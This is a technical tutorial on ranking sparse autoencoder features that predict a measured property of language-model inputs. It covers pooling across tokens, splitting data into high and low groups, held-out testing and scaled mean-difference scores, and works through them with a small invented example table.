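# Finding sparse autoencoder features that predict high or low values of a measured property

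## Sparse autoencoders, features and probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers who study language models use SAEs to break that activity into interpretable pieces called features. One feature might respond to text about bridges, another to misspelled words. Researchers can also measure a property on the same inputs, such as whether the model answered a question correctly or refused a request. Some features will be more active when the property is high and others when it is low, but most will be unrelated to it, so researchers need a way to select the relevant ones.

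*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse codes to neuroscientists of the 1990s, who represented each natural image as a combination of a few basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. SAEs apply the same idea to a neural network's activations.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. SAE researchers most often work with the residual stream, a running total for each token to which every layer adds its output.

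The individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have coordinates, so each concept gets its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap. Under this explanation, an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength. Barez and colleagues find good support for the claim that some concepts are represented this way, and substantial evidence that not all are.

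An SAE looks for the directions in two steps. Write x for an activation of n numbers:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, scores x against M learned patterns, the rows of the matrix W_enc. It adds an offset to each score and applies σ, a function that turns low scores into zeros. The result, the code z, is a list of M nonnegative numbers, most of them zero. Each coordinate of z is a feature. The decoder, in the lower line, rebuilds the activation from the code. Column i of W_dec is a vector d_i with as many entries as x, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls the feature's decoder direction. If only features 12 and 407 are active on a token, with values 3.0 and 0.5, then x̂ = b_dec + 3.0 d₁₂ + 0.5 d₄₀₇.

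Training pushes x̂ towards x. That aim alone would achieve little, since M is much larger than n and so wide a code could simply copy its input. The designer therefore has to force most of the code to zero. The original method adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

A larger λ gives a sparser code. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient training can't reduce it. The sum of feature values has a usable gradient, but penalizing it also shrinks the values of features that are clearly present. Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the largest scores and setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Designers also commonly fix the length of every decoder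 direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. With unit directions, a feature's value is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so many analysts download a trained one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features and targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for smaller models of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The largest of these efforts, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained dictionaries of roughly 1,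 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that its autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% could therefore be missing, and no feature can show how a measured property depends on the missing part. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The number of features available to relate to a property can therefore be much smaller than the size of the dictionary.

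### Features arrive without labels

SAE training does not specify what each numbered coordinate should respond to, so someone has to work that out afterwards. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes features from concepts. A feature is a number that the SAE computes, and a concept is a quality, stated in ordinary language, that a text may or may not have. A feature is interpretable when its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept.

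The usual way to work out what a feature represents is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly. *DECODE* (2026) gives two simple examples. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" represents mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" represents typing errors. Templeton and colleagues looked at the top 20 texts for each feature they presented, and found that one feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

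Researchers use a language model to interpret the features of a whole dictionary. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the model receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use ten phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. The second set helps rule out descriptions that fit both sets equally well. A common way to check a description is to test whether a second reader, usually also a language model, can use it to predict where the feature fires in new text.

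Even a description that passes the check is only a hypothesis, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites earlier advice to treat it as one. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an accurate description can also fail to single out its feature, since it may fit many others in the dictionary. Two features labelled "medical terms" may fire on different texts, and only one may correlate with the model's errors.

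### Linear probes and held-out data

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property from a network's activations. The linear kind takes a weighted sum of its inputs:

ŷ = g(w · x + b)

where the fit to recorded examples determines the weights w and the offset b. If the property is a number, such as the model's prediction error on a token, g leaves the sum as it is and the probe is a linear regression. If the property divides the examples into two groups, such as right and wrong answers, the usual choice is logistic regression, in which g(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, use both on multiple-choice questions. They fit logistic regressions to predict whether the model answers wrongly, and linear regressions to predict the margin by which the correct answer's score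 exceeds that of the strongest wrong one.

A probe can take either the whole activation x or the SAE's code z as input. A probe on x may predict very well, but its weights attach to coordinates that nobody can interpret. A probe on z has one weight per feature. In a logistic regression, raising feature i by one unit multiplies the predicted odds by e^(w_i) if the other features stay fixed, but in real text they usually change too.

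A common measure of a two-group probe is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no".

None of these scores means much on the examples used to fit the probe. With 1,000 prompts and 16,000 features, a linear model can usually fit any 1,000 labels exactly, even random ones. The analyst therefore scores the probe on examples kept out of the fit. In practice, analysts use training data to fit the weights, validation data to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty, and test data for the final score.

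Test data no longer give a fair estimate of performance once they have been used to choose a probe or feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if they had built probes from a large set of SAEs and reported the one with the best test score, SAEs might have seemed to beat simpler methods only because they had more chances to score well. They instead chose the probe with the best validation score and reported its test score. Choosing features requires the same separation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues split their questions roughly 60/20/20, searched for features with the first two parts, and kept the last for experiments on the features they had chosen.

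Testing on held-out data can reveal correlations that arose by chance in the original sample, but not confounds that are present in both sets of data. If a model does badly on long questions, for example, a feature that only tracks length will predict errors on new questions too. Barez and colleagues recommend another safeguard, a control task in which the same kind of probe is fitted to random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the activations encode the property.

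### Too many features to read

Selection is necessary because there are 16,000 to a million features that might predict a single measured property, and a person can carefully inspect perhaps fifty. At five minutes per feature, inspecting fifty takes about four hours, and inspecting 16,000 would take more than 1,300 hours.

Ready-made descriptions reduce how much an analyst has to read, but the analyst still has to rank the features, because a description covers only what a feature seems to respond to, not whether it correlates with the property. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which 61,521 already had descriptions. To compare the outputs of different language models, they still ranked the features by how much more often each one fired on one model's responses than on another's. They then wrote new descriptions for the top 200 because some of the existing ones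 were bad.

Searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary seems useful when the analyst doesn't already know which concept to look for. If the analyst already suspects a concept, there are more direct tools, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for SAE probes over ordinary ones across 113 classification tasks. Peng and colleagues reply that such tasks name the concept in advance. In their examples of good uses, the analyst wants to find out which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline, or that a speech in Congress came from one party. The dictionary then supplies candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand. Because only fifty of them reach the reader, the list is useful only if the ranking selects the right ones.

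The two main ways to rank features are to compare each feature's average activation between examples with high and low values of the property, and to fit a sparse probe, which is limited to a few features.

### Three claims about a feature

"This feature predicts errors" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Saying that a feature predicts errors can mean that the feature correlates with them, so its value tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong. This claim concerns one feature at a time, and the analyst can check it from recorded values alone.

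Saying that a feature predicts errors can also mean that it helps to predict them alongside other features. Whether it helps depends on what those other features are. Suppose two features fire on the same medical questions, and the model does badly on them. Both features correlate with errors, but adding one to a probe that already uses the other doesn't improve its predictions. Conversely, a feature that is useless by itself can help in combination. Suppose feature A rises with both the difficulty and the length of a question, while feature B rises only with length. If length is unrelated to both errors and difficulty, B alone doesn't predict errors, and a ranking of single features would put it near the bottom. But subtracting B from A removes the part of A that reflects only length, so the two together predict errors better than A alone.

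Linking a feature to errors can also mean that changing the feature changes the errors. Testing this requires altering the activation while the model runs, because recorded values alone can't show it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues list several ways in which a feature could track wrong answers without producing them. It might follow the model's uncertainty, the topic, the answer format or the position of an option in the list. Its decoder direction might also have little to do with the difference between the correct answer and its rival, so adding more of the feature would not directly favour either.

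*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a feature's rank can't be read as the size of its effect. Google's Gemma 2 9B model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A method that scores features from recorded data alone selected 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature's contribution barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature's contribution raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit to the activation was four times as large. The authors picked this example after the fact to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

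The word "feature" has two meanings in this field, which makes it easy to confuse prediction with causation. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects it, but in most work on SAEs the word means any coordinate of the code, regardless of what it does in the model.

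## Turning a measured property into high and low groups

Every method for selecting features starts from a table with one row per example, columns for the feature values, and a final column for the measured property, or metric. Before fitting a probe, the analyst has to decide what counts as one example, how to reduce a feature's many values within an example to one number, and whether to keep the metric as a number or sort the examples into high and low groups.

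### What counts as one example

A metric can have one value per token, per prompt or per model. Prediction error has one value per token because a language model predicts every token of a text. Answer correctness has one value per prompt. A benchmark score has one value per model or per checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

The number of independent data points can be far smaller than the number of tokens recorded. Suppose a researcher has 12 checkpoints, each with its own benchmark score, and records features on a million tokens per checkpoint. The data table should have 12 rows, one per checkpoint, because more tokens make each feature's average more precise but add no new scores to compare the averages with. If the researcher instead gave every token its own row and copied the checkpoint's score onto it, a significance test would use a sample size of 12 million, and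 tiny differences between checkpoints would look highly significant.

Twelve checkpoints are very few for a search through 16,000 features. If six checkpoints score high and six low, a feature unrelated to the score has a 1 in 924 chance of taking its six largest values on the six high checkpoints. Among 16,000 unrelated features, about 17 would do so by chance. Checkpoints from a single training run also resemble their neighbours, so they provide less independent evidence than 12 separately trained models.

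Data recorded per token have a milder version of this problem. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a property at about 247,000 tokens from only 300 passages. They fitted their probes on a random 150,000 tokens and tested them on the rest, so the same passages supplied both training and test data. Their scores therefore measure how well the probes work on new tokens from passages used in training, which is an easier test than new passages. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, faced a similar problem because they sampled several answers to each question. They put all the answers to a given question in either the training set or the test set.

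A larger unit can be better than the smallest one available. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two language models predict the same text, and it uses words as its unit, though it could have used anything from tokens to documents. Tokens are harder for people to interpret, and different models split text into different tokens. Sentences are hard to mark off in code or mathematics, and an average over a sentence can hide a difference on a single word. The paper's 80 million words support conclusions about how two particular models differ, but each pair of models is only one example when the question is whether larger models in general predict certain words better.

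### Pooling a feature over tokens

When the metric has one value per prompt, each feature still has a value at every token. Pooling reduces these to one number. If z_i(t) is the value of feature i at token t of a prompt with T tokens, the usual choices are:

last token: z_i(T)

mean: (1/T) Σ_t z_i(t)

maximum: max_t z_i(t)

Suppose a feature for chemical names fires once in a 40-token prompt, with a value of 8 at the twelfth token. Its pooled value is 0 if we take the last token, 0.2 if we take the mean and 8 if we take the maximum.

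Reading only the last token discards the feature's activations on earlier tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that the last token's activation can still hold a summary of the text, because the model computes it with access to all the earlier tokens. But that summary may show up in features other than the one that fired on the chemical name. The mean counts every token equally, so it dilutes a feature that fires on only a few. The maximum preserves a brief, strong response, but it ignores how often the feature fired, and one outlier can determine it. It also tends to rise with prompt length, since a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire.

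No single method was best in every experiment. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *AbsTopK* (2025) used SAE features on 35 classification tasks and found that the mean worked slightly better than the maximum.

Tillman and Mossing worked with a version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE of about 512,000 features. Probes on the SAE's features generally did much better with each feature's maximum across the tokens than with its value at the last token. The exception was the sentiment of film reviews, where the last token did better. They hypothesize that most of the information about sentiment sits at the last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. Taking the maximum made probes on raw activations worse. This difference makes sense if a feature is zero except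 where its concept appears, because its maximum then measures how strongly the concept appeared anywhere in the text. By contrast, the largest value of a raw coordinate could come from any of the concepts that share it.

It seems best to choose the pooling method on validation data, and the analyst should use the same method to fit a probe and to apply it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, scored every token with them and kept the highest score. This did worse than scoring the last token alone in every case. The experiment did not include directions fitted on all the tokens, so it is evidence against fitting with one pooling method and applying another, not against taking the maximum.

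Comparisons between SAE probes and ordinary probes need the same care. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that in experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled SAE features looked better until the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

### Keeping the number or forming groups

The simplest target is the metric itself. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) predicted the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, unfold. They ran the amino-acid sequences through a protein language model, averaged 10,240 SAE features over each sequence, and fitted a linear regression to 522 sequences. They took features with large positive weights as predictors of high temperatures and those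 with large negative weights as predictors of low ones, so they didn't need a temperature cut-off. On 147 test sequences, the rank correlation between predicted and measured temperatures was 0.787, compared with 0.780 for a regression on the full activations.

The feature with the largest positive weight fired at a position that biologists already knew to matter for stability. Several of the top ten features on each side were hard to interpret. The researchers had fine-tuned the protein model on the same kind of temperature data before training the SAE. An SAE trained on the original model gave no such clear correlations, so the method may find less in a model that hasn't first been trained on the metric.

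A numerical metric can also come from many binary choices. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Google's Gemma 3 27B repeatedly chose which of two tasks to carry out. The experimenter fitted a preference score for each of 10,000 tasks, using about 15 comparisons per task. A linear probe on the full activation at the token marking the start of the model's turn predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.86.

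Regression on the raw number uses every example and accounts for how far apart their values are. But a few extreme values can dominate the fit, and a regression weight is harder to explain than a difference between high and low groups of texts, which the analyst can read side by side.

A median split puts the upper half of the examples in one group and the lower half in the other. It keeps every example but ignores how far each one is from the median. If the median accuracy is 50%, prompts at 45% and 55% go into opposite groups, while prompts at 55% and 100% go into the same one. Sampling noise will also put many prompts near the median in the wrong group. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, its measured accuracy over 20 attempts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points.

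Dropping the middle avoids many of these mistakes. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, worked out how much precision it costs. They wanted to explain a regression of votes on income to general readers by comparing rich and poor voters. Here the metric takes the place of income, and the feature's value takes the place of the vote. Suppose the analyst has n examples and keeps a fraction f of them at each end. D is the difference between the two groups' average metric values, and σ² is the variance of the feature around a straight line. Dividing the difference between the feature's two averages by D gives an estimate of the slope, with variance

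2σ² / (n f D²)

A larger f includes more examples but moves the groups closer together, which shrinks D. The best f balances these two effects. Efficiency is the variance of the ordinary regression slope divided by the variance of the slope estimated from the two groups, so a comparison with 81% efficiency on 100 examples is about as precise as a regression on 81 examples.

| Distribution of the metric | Efficiency of a median split | Best efficiency with the middle dropped | Share kept at each end |
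|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 89% | 33% |
| Normal | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Laplace (long tails) | 49% | 74% | 18% |
| t with 4 degrees of freedom (long tails) | 52% | 69% | 21% |

Gelman and Park recommend keeping a quarter to a third of the data at each end. Keeping much less lowers efficiency. For a normally distributed metric, keeping only the top and bottom tenths gives about 62% efficiency by the formula, which is no better than a median split.

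These figures assume a straight-line relationship with normally distributed errors of equal size. An SAE feature that is zero on most examples fits these assumptions poorly, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many examples to keep. In *Gary McClelland agrees with me* (Gelman, 2015), McClelland also argues that the calculation wrongly holds the residual variance fixed, and that the figures are correct only when the two variables are uncorrelated. This objection probably matters little for most features in a dictionary, because they have almost no correlation with any one metric, but it matters more for the few strongly correlated features that the analyst is looking for.

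Psychologists often compare extreme groups to make an effect easier to detect. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) shows that this works only for a fixed number of examples. Suppose a laboratory can measure accuracy on 400 prompts but record features for only 200. Recording features for the 100 prompts with the highest accuracy and the 100 with the lowest gives a more sensitive test than recording them for 200 random prompts. If the laboratory already has features for all 400, discarding the middle 200 loses information.

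Dropping the middle also makes a relationship look stronger than it is. If a feature and a normally distributed metric have a correlation of 0.30 across all prompts, the correlation rises to about 0.39 when only the top and bottom quarters of the metric are kept. Preacher and colleagues therefore advise against treating a standardized effect from extreme groups as the effect in the whole population. The same caution applies to a probe tested only on extreme prompts, because the test leaves out borderline cases.

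To build a dataset of right and wrong answers, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. The labels are clean, but the probe's score doesn't cover questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

Comparing only the extreme groups can also hide a curved relationship. A feature that tracks the model's uncertainty might be strongest on questions the model gets right half the time, and weak on those it always gets right or always gets wrong. The feature's average would then be almost the same in the high and low groups. A straight-line regression could miss the feature too, but a plot that includes the middle of the data would show the curve.

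If the feature activations are already saved, there is little reason to drop the middle examples when calculating scores. The high and low groups are still useful for choosing which texts to read, and which prompts to record when recording takes a lot of compute.

### Three metrics in use

Engels and colleagues measured an SAE's reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², for each token and kept it as a raw number. They used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so they dropped the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token passage to keep position in the text from affecting the result. Linear probes generally explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error, but less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, including the model's loss and the number of active features, did much worse. Token identity was the only predictor that beat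 the probes, and it did so only in the first few layers.

That 2024 experiment showed that the error is predictable, but it didn't identify any features, because the probes used the full activation. To list predictive features, an analyst would have to fit a second regression on the SAE's feature activations. Even then, those features might only mark the kinds of text that the SAE handles badly.

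People's choices between two responses need no cut-off, because the metric already has two values. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven datasets of such choices. Each example was a pair of responses to the same prompt, so differences in prompts could not explain why one response won. They represented each response as an embedding, a vector that summarizes a text, and trained an SAE on the difference between the two embeddings. The SAE had only 32 features, with about four active on each pair. Unlike the features described so far, these can have negative values, and the sign shows which response has more of the concept.

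A logistic regression on the 32 features predicted the choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A language model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count because people often prefer longer responses. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings and lists raised it by 19.

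Some features predict that a response will be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another. Responses with flippant jokes were more likely to be preferred on LMArena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. A list of features that predict preference therefore applies only to the people and prompts in one dataset, and even there it can be misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts.

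Tjuatja and Neubig measured the gap between two models' probabilities for the same word. They represented each word as a vector of 770 numbers, with 768 from an embedding of the word in its context and two for the models' probabilities. They then trained an SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors. The SAE might otherwise have ignored the two probabilities, so the researchers scaled them up to 70% of the input's total magnitude. This helps the SAE find groups of words on which the models differ, but the features can't show whether the text alone predicts the gap, because the SAE's input included both probabilities.

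They also started from the features instead of from high and low groups. For each feature, they took the words on which it fired most strongly, up to 50, and measured the gap between the probabilities that the two models gave each word. They kept the feature if the median gap was more than 0.1 in probability or more than 1 in log probability. A gap of 1 in log probability means that one model gave the word about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. They had first used a t-test on the average gap, but it kept features on which the supposedly better model often did worse. The median cut-offs removed most features for which fewer than 70% of the gaps favoured the same model as the median.

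In a comparison of two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the larger model was better at predicting casual and vernacular dialogue in literary text, with a median gap of about 0.20 and 75% of the words in its favour. The smaller model was better at predicting a tab that follows another tab in stories, with a median gap of 0.999 and every word in its favour. In another comparison, the smaller model's chat version predicted the text worse overall than the original, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.9 against 9.9. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features. The two results are compatible because a count of features ignores how many words each one covers and how large the gaps are.

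### A small example

The following sections use a small table of invented numbers. The metric is the share of a prompt's 20 sampled answers that are correct. H1 to H4 are the prompts with the highest shares, and L1 to L4 are those with the lowest. Each entry is a feature's pooled value on one prompt. Eight prompts are far too few for a real search, but they let the reader do the calculations by hand.

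| Feature | Fires on | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | widely known people | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | widely known scientists | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | obscure places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | a formatting pattern | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 9 |

Feature A fires on three of the high prompts. Feature B fires on two of the same three, as expected, since well-known scientists are also well-known people. Feature C fires only on low prompts. Feature D fires on all eight prompts, with much larger values than the other features, and its values in the two groups overlap.

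## Ranking features by the difference between group means

The simplest way to rank features is by the mean gap between the high and low groups. For feature j, this is

g_j = mean(z_j | high) − mean(z_j | low)

where z_j is the feature's pooled value on a prompt. The features with the largest positive gaps make up the high list, and those with the largest negative gaps make up the low list. There is no model to fit. A program goes through the examples once, keeps two running sums for each feature, and sorts the results.

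In the small example, feature D has the largest gap, +2.0, with an average of 11 on the high prompts and 9 on the low ones. A follows with +1.5 and B with +1.0, and C has −0.75. An analyst reading the high list from the top would start with D, a formatting pattern whose values overlap in the two groups, because D has large values everywhere.

Researchers ranked single coordinates of a network this way before SAEs became common. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) looked for the coordinates of multilingual models that carry grammatical properties such as tense and number. For properties with more than two values, they summed the absolute differences in means over all pairs of values. In one layer with 768 coordinates, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common. Chance would give about 13, so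 noise in either dataset is very unlikely to explain the overlap. In most cases, the ranking also overlapped more with a ranking by linear probe weights than with the third ranking they tested.

### Putting features on the same scale

Dividing each gap by the feature's ordinary spread removes D's advantage. The usual measure of spread is the pooled within-group standard deviation:

s_j² = (1/n) × [ Σ_high (z_j − high mean)² + Σ_low (z_j − low mean)² ]

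For A, the squared deviations add up to 3 in the high group and 0 in the low group. With n = 8, s is √(3/8) = 0.61, and the scaled gap is 1.5 / 0.61 = +2.45. For D, the squared deviations add up to 28, s is 1.87, and the scaled gap is +1.07. Many textbooks divide by n − 2 instead of n, which shrinks every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The table gives this score and several alternatives.

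| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.75 | +2.0 |
| Gap / within-group standard deviation | +2.45 | +1.41 | −2.45 | +1.07 |
| Gap after z-scoring | +1.55 | +1.15 | −1.55 | +0.94 |
| Gap / mean nonzero value | +0.75 | +0.50 | −0.75 | +0.20 |
| Difference in firing rate | +0.75 | +0.50 | −0.75 | 0 |
| AUC of the feature alone | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Mutual information, fires or not (bits) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0 |

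After scaling, A ranks first on the high list and D drops to last. C's score now equals A's in size but has the opposite sign. Each fires on three prompts from one group and none from the other, and C had looked weaker only because its activations are half as large.

Z-scoring subtracts a feature's overall mean and divides by its standard deviation across all the examples. The gap between the group means increases this standard deviation, so the scores are smaller than when dividing by the within-group standard deviation, but for fixed group sizes the order is the same. The correlation between a feature and a 0/1 group label also gives this order. The order can change if the analyst takes the standard deviation from other text, where a feature may fire much more or less often.

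Dividing by the mean nonzero value expresses the gap relative to the feature's typical strength when it fires. For a feature that always fires at the same strength, the result equals the difference in firing rate, as it does for A, B and C. The difference in firing rate doesn't account for strength, so it is zero for D, which fires on every prompt, even though D's values are somewhat higher in the high group.

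Two features can have the same difference in firing rate but differ in how selective they are. Suppose one fires on 10% of high prompts and no low ones, while another fires on 55% of high prompts and 45% of low ones. Both differences are ten percentage points. If each feature fires at a constant strength, the within-group scaling gives 0.47 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so it ranks the rare, selective feature higher.

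Scaling by the standard deviation also reduces the influence of outliers. A feature that fires on just one of 100 high prompts, with a value of 500, and on none of 100 low prompts has a raw gap of 5 but a scaled gap of 0.14.

The AUC depends only on the order of the values, and a tie counts as half. D's value is larger on the high prompt in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives 0.75. B gets the same score in a different way, with 8 wins and 8 ties. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, rank features by a rescaled AUC that they call selectivity:

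selectivity = 2 × | AUC − 0.5 |

Researchers trained SAEs on an image model's activations for about 24,800 photographs of *Heliconius* butterflies. Some subspecies of two *Heliconius* species mimic each other so closely that telling them apart takes an expert. For each of three such pairs, the researchers took each feature's maximum activation over the image, ranked the features by selectivity, and had a co-author who knows the butterflies examine the top five. For each pair, three to five of these features matched traits that biologists already use to tell the two apart, though the ranking used only the species labels and no list of traits. One of the images that most strongly activated a top feature turned out to have the wrong species label. The test was small, with 15 features and one expert, but it is close to the intended use of such a ranking.

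The absolute value in the selectivity formula discards the sign. In the example, A and C would both score 0.75, so the analyst would have to check the group means to see which one goes with accurate answers.

Mutual information also has no sign. It measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about the group. With two equal groups, the uncertainty starts at one bit, and knowing whether A fires removes 0.55 bits. Mutual information can find relationships that averages can miss. For example, if a feature has middling values on low prompts and either very small or very large values on high prompts, its mean gap may be zero while its mutual information is high. However, estimating mutual information for continuous values requires more data and more choices by the analyst than estimating a mean.

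*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which searched language models for single neurons that respond to a concept, compares the mean difference, mutual information and the F-statistic as ways of ranking neurons. With two groups, ranking by the F-statistic gives the same order as dividing the mean difference by the within-group standard deviation and ignoring its sign, because the F-statistic is proportional to the square of that ratio. The paper recommends the plain mean difference when speed matters most.

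Another possible score is the slope of a linear regression that predicts the group (1 for high, 0 for low) from one feature. Guo and colleagues point out that the mean gap fixes this slope up to a rescaling. If p is the share of examples in the high group, then

slope_j = p(1 − p) g_j / var(z_j)

The rescaling can change the ranking because it differs between features. The slopes are −0.80 for C, +0.40 for A, +0.33 for B and +0.11 for D. By absolute size, C now ranks above A, again because C fires at half the strength, so each unit of C counts for more. Ranking by raw slope favours features with small values, whereas ranking by raw gap favours those with large values.

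The difference between group means divided by the within-group standard deviation seems a sensible default for choosing which features to read. It takes little compute, shows which group has the higher mean, and doesn't depend on a feature's units. The raw difference instead measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between the groups' activations.

### Starting from a direction in activation space

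An analyst can also compare the groups before applying the SAE. The average activation of the high group minus that of the low group is a single vector, the difference-in-means direction:

v = mean(x | high) − mean(x | low)

This vector can serve as a probe, since v · x tends to be larger on high examples. To learn which features it involves, the analyst compares it with each feature's encoder direction (its row of W_enc) or decoder direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

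The encoder comparison has an exact meaning. Before the function σ turns low scores into zeros, feature j has the score, or pre-activation,

a_j = w_j · x + b_j

where w_j is the encoder direction and b_j the offset. The offset is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other:

mean(a_j | high) − mean(a_j | low) = w_j · v

So w_j · v is the difference between the groups' mean pre-activations. It generally differs from g_j, because g_j compares means taken after σ, which gives the same output for every pre-activation below its threshold. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a feature's pre-activations are 3, −5, −5 and −5 on four high examples and −1 on each of four low ones. The means are −3 and −1, so w_j · v is −2. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, the feature's values become 3, 0, 0 and 0 in the high group and all zeros in the low group,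 so g_j is +0.75. Ranking by w_j · v therefore puts the feature on the low list, even though it fires only on a high example. In a top-k SAE, w_j · v and g_j also differ because whether a feature keeps its value depends on the pre-activations of all the others.

Running v through the encoder doesn't solve this, because the encoder would add back the offset that the subtraction cancelled and turn negative gaps into zeros.

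The decoder comparison relates to the mean gap in another way. Any activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, x = b_dec + Σ z_i d_i + e. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

v = Σ g_i d_i + Δe

where Δe is the difference between the groups' average errors. With decoder directions of length one, the raw mean gap is therefore the exact amount of each feature's direction in v, apart from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. (This holds for activations at a single token or averaged over tokens, but not for features pooled by their maximum.) Multiplying both sides by d_j gives

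d_j · v = g_j + Σ_{i≠j} g_i (d_i · d_j) + d_j · Δe

The middle term can distort the ranking because decoder directions overlap, so a feature's score also depends on its neighbours' gaps. Suppose one feature has a gap of 1, another never fires in either group, and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.8. If nothing else differs between the groups, the feature that never fires has a cosine of 0.8 with v and ranks second in the dictionary. The analyst can catch such cases by checking g_j for every feature on the list.

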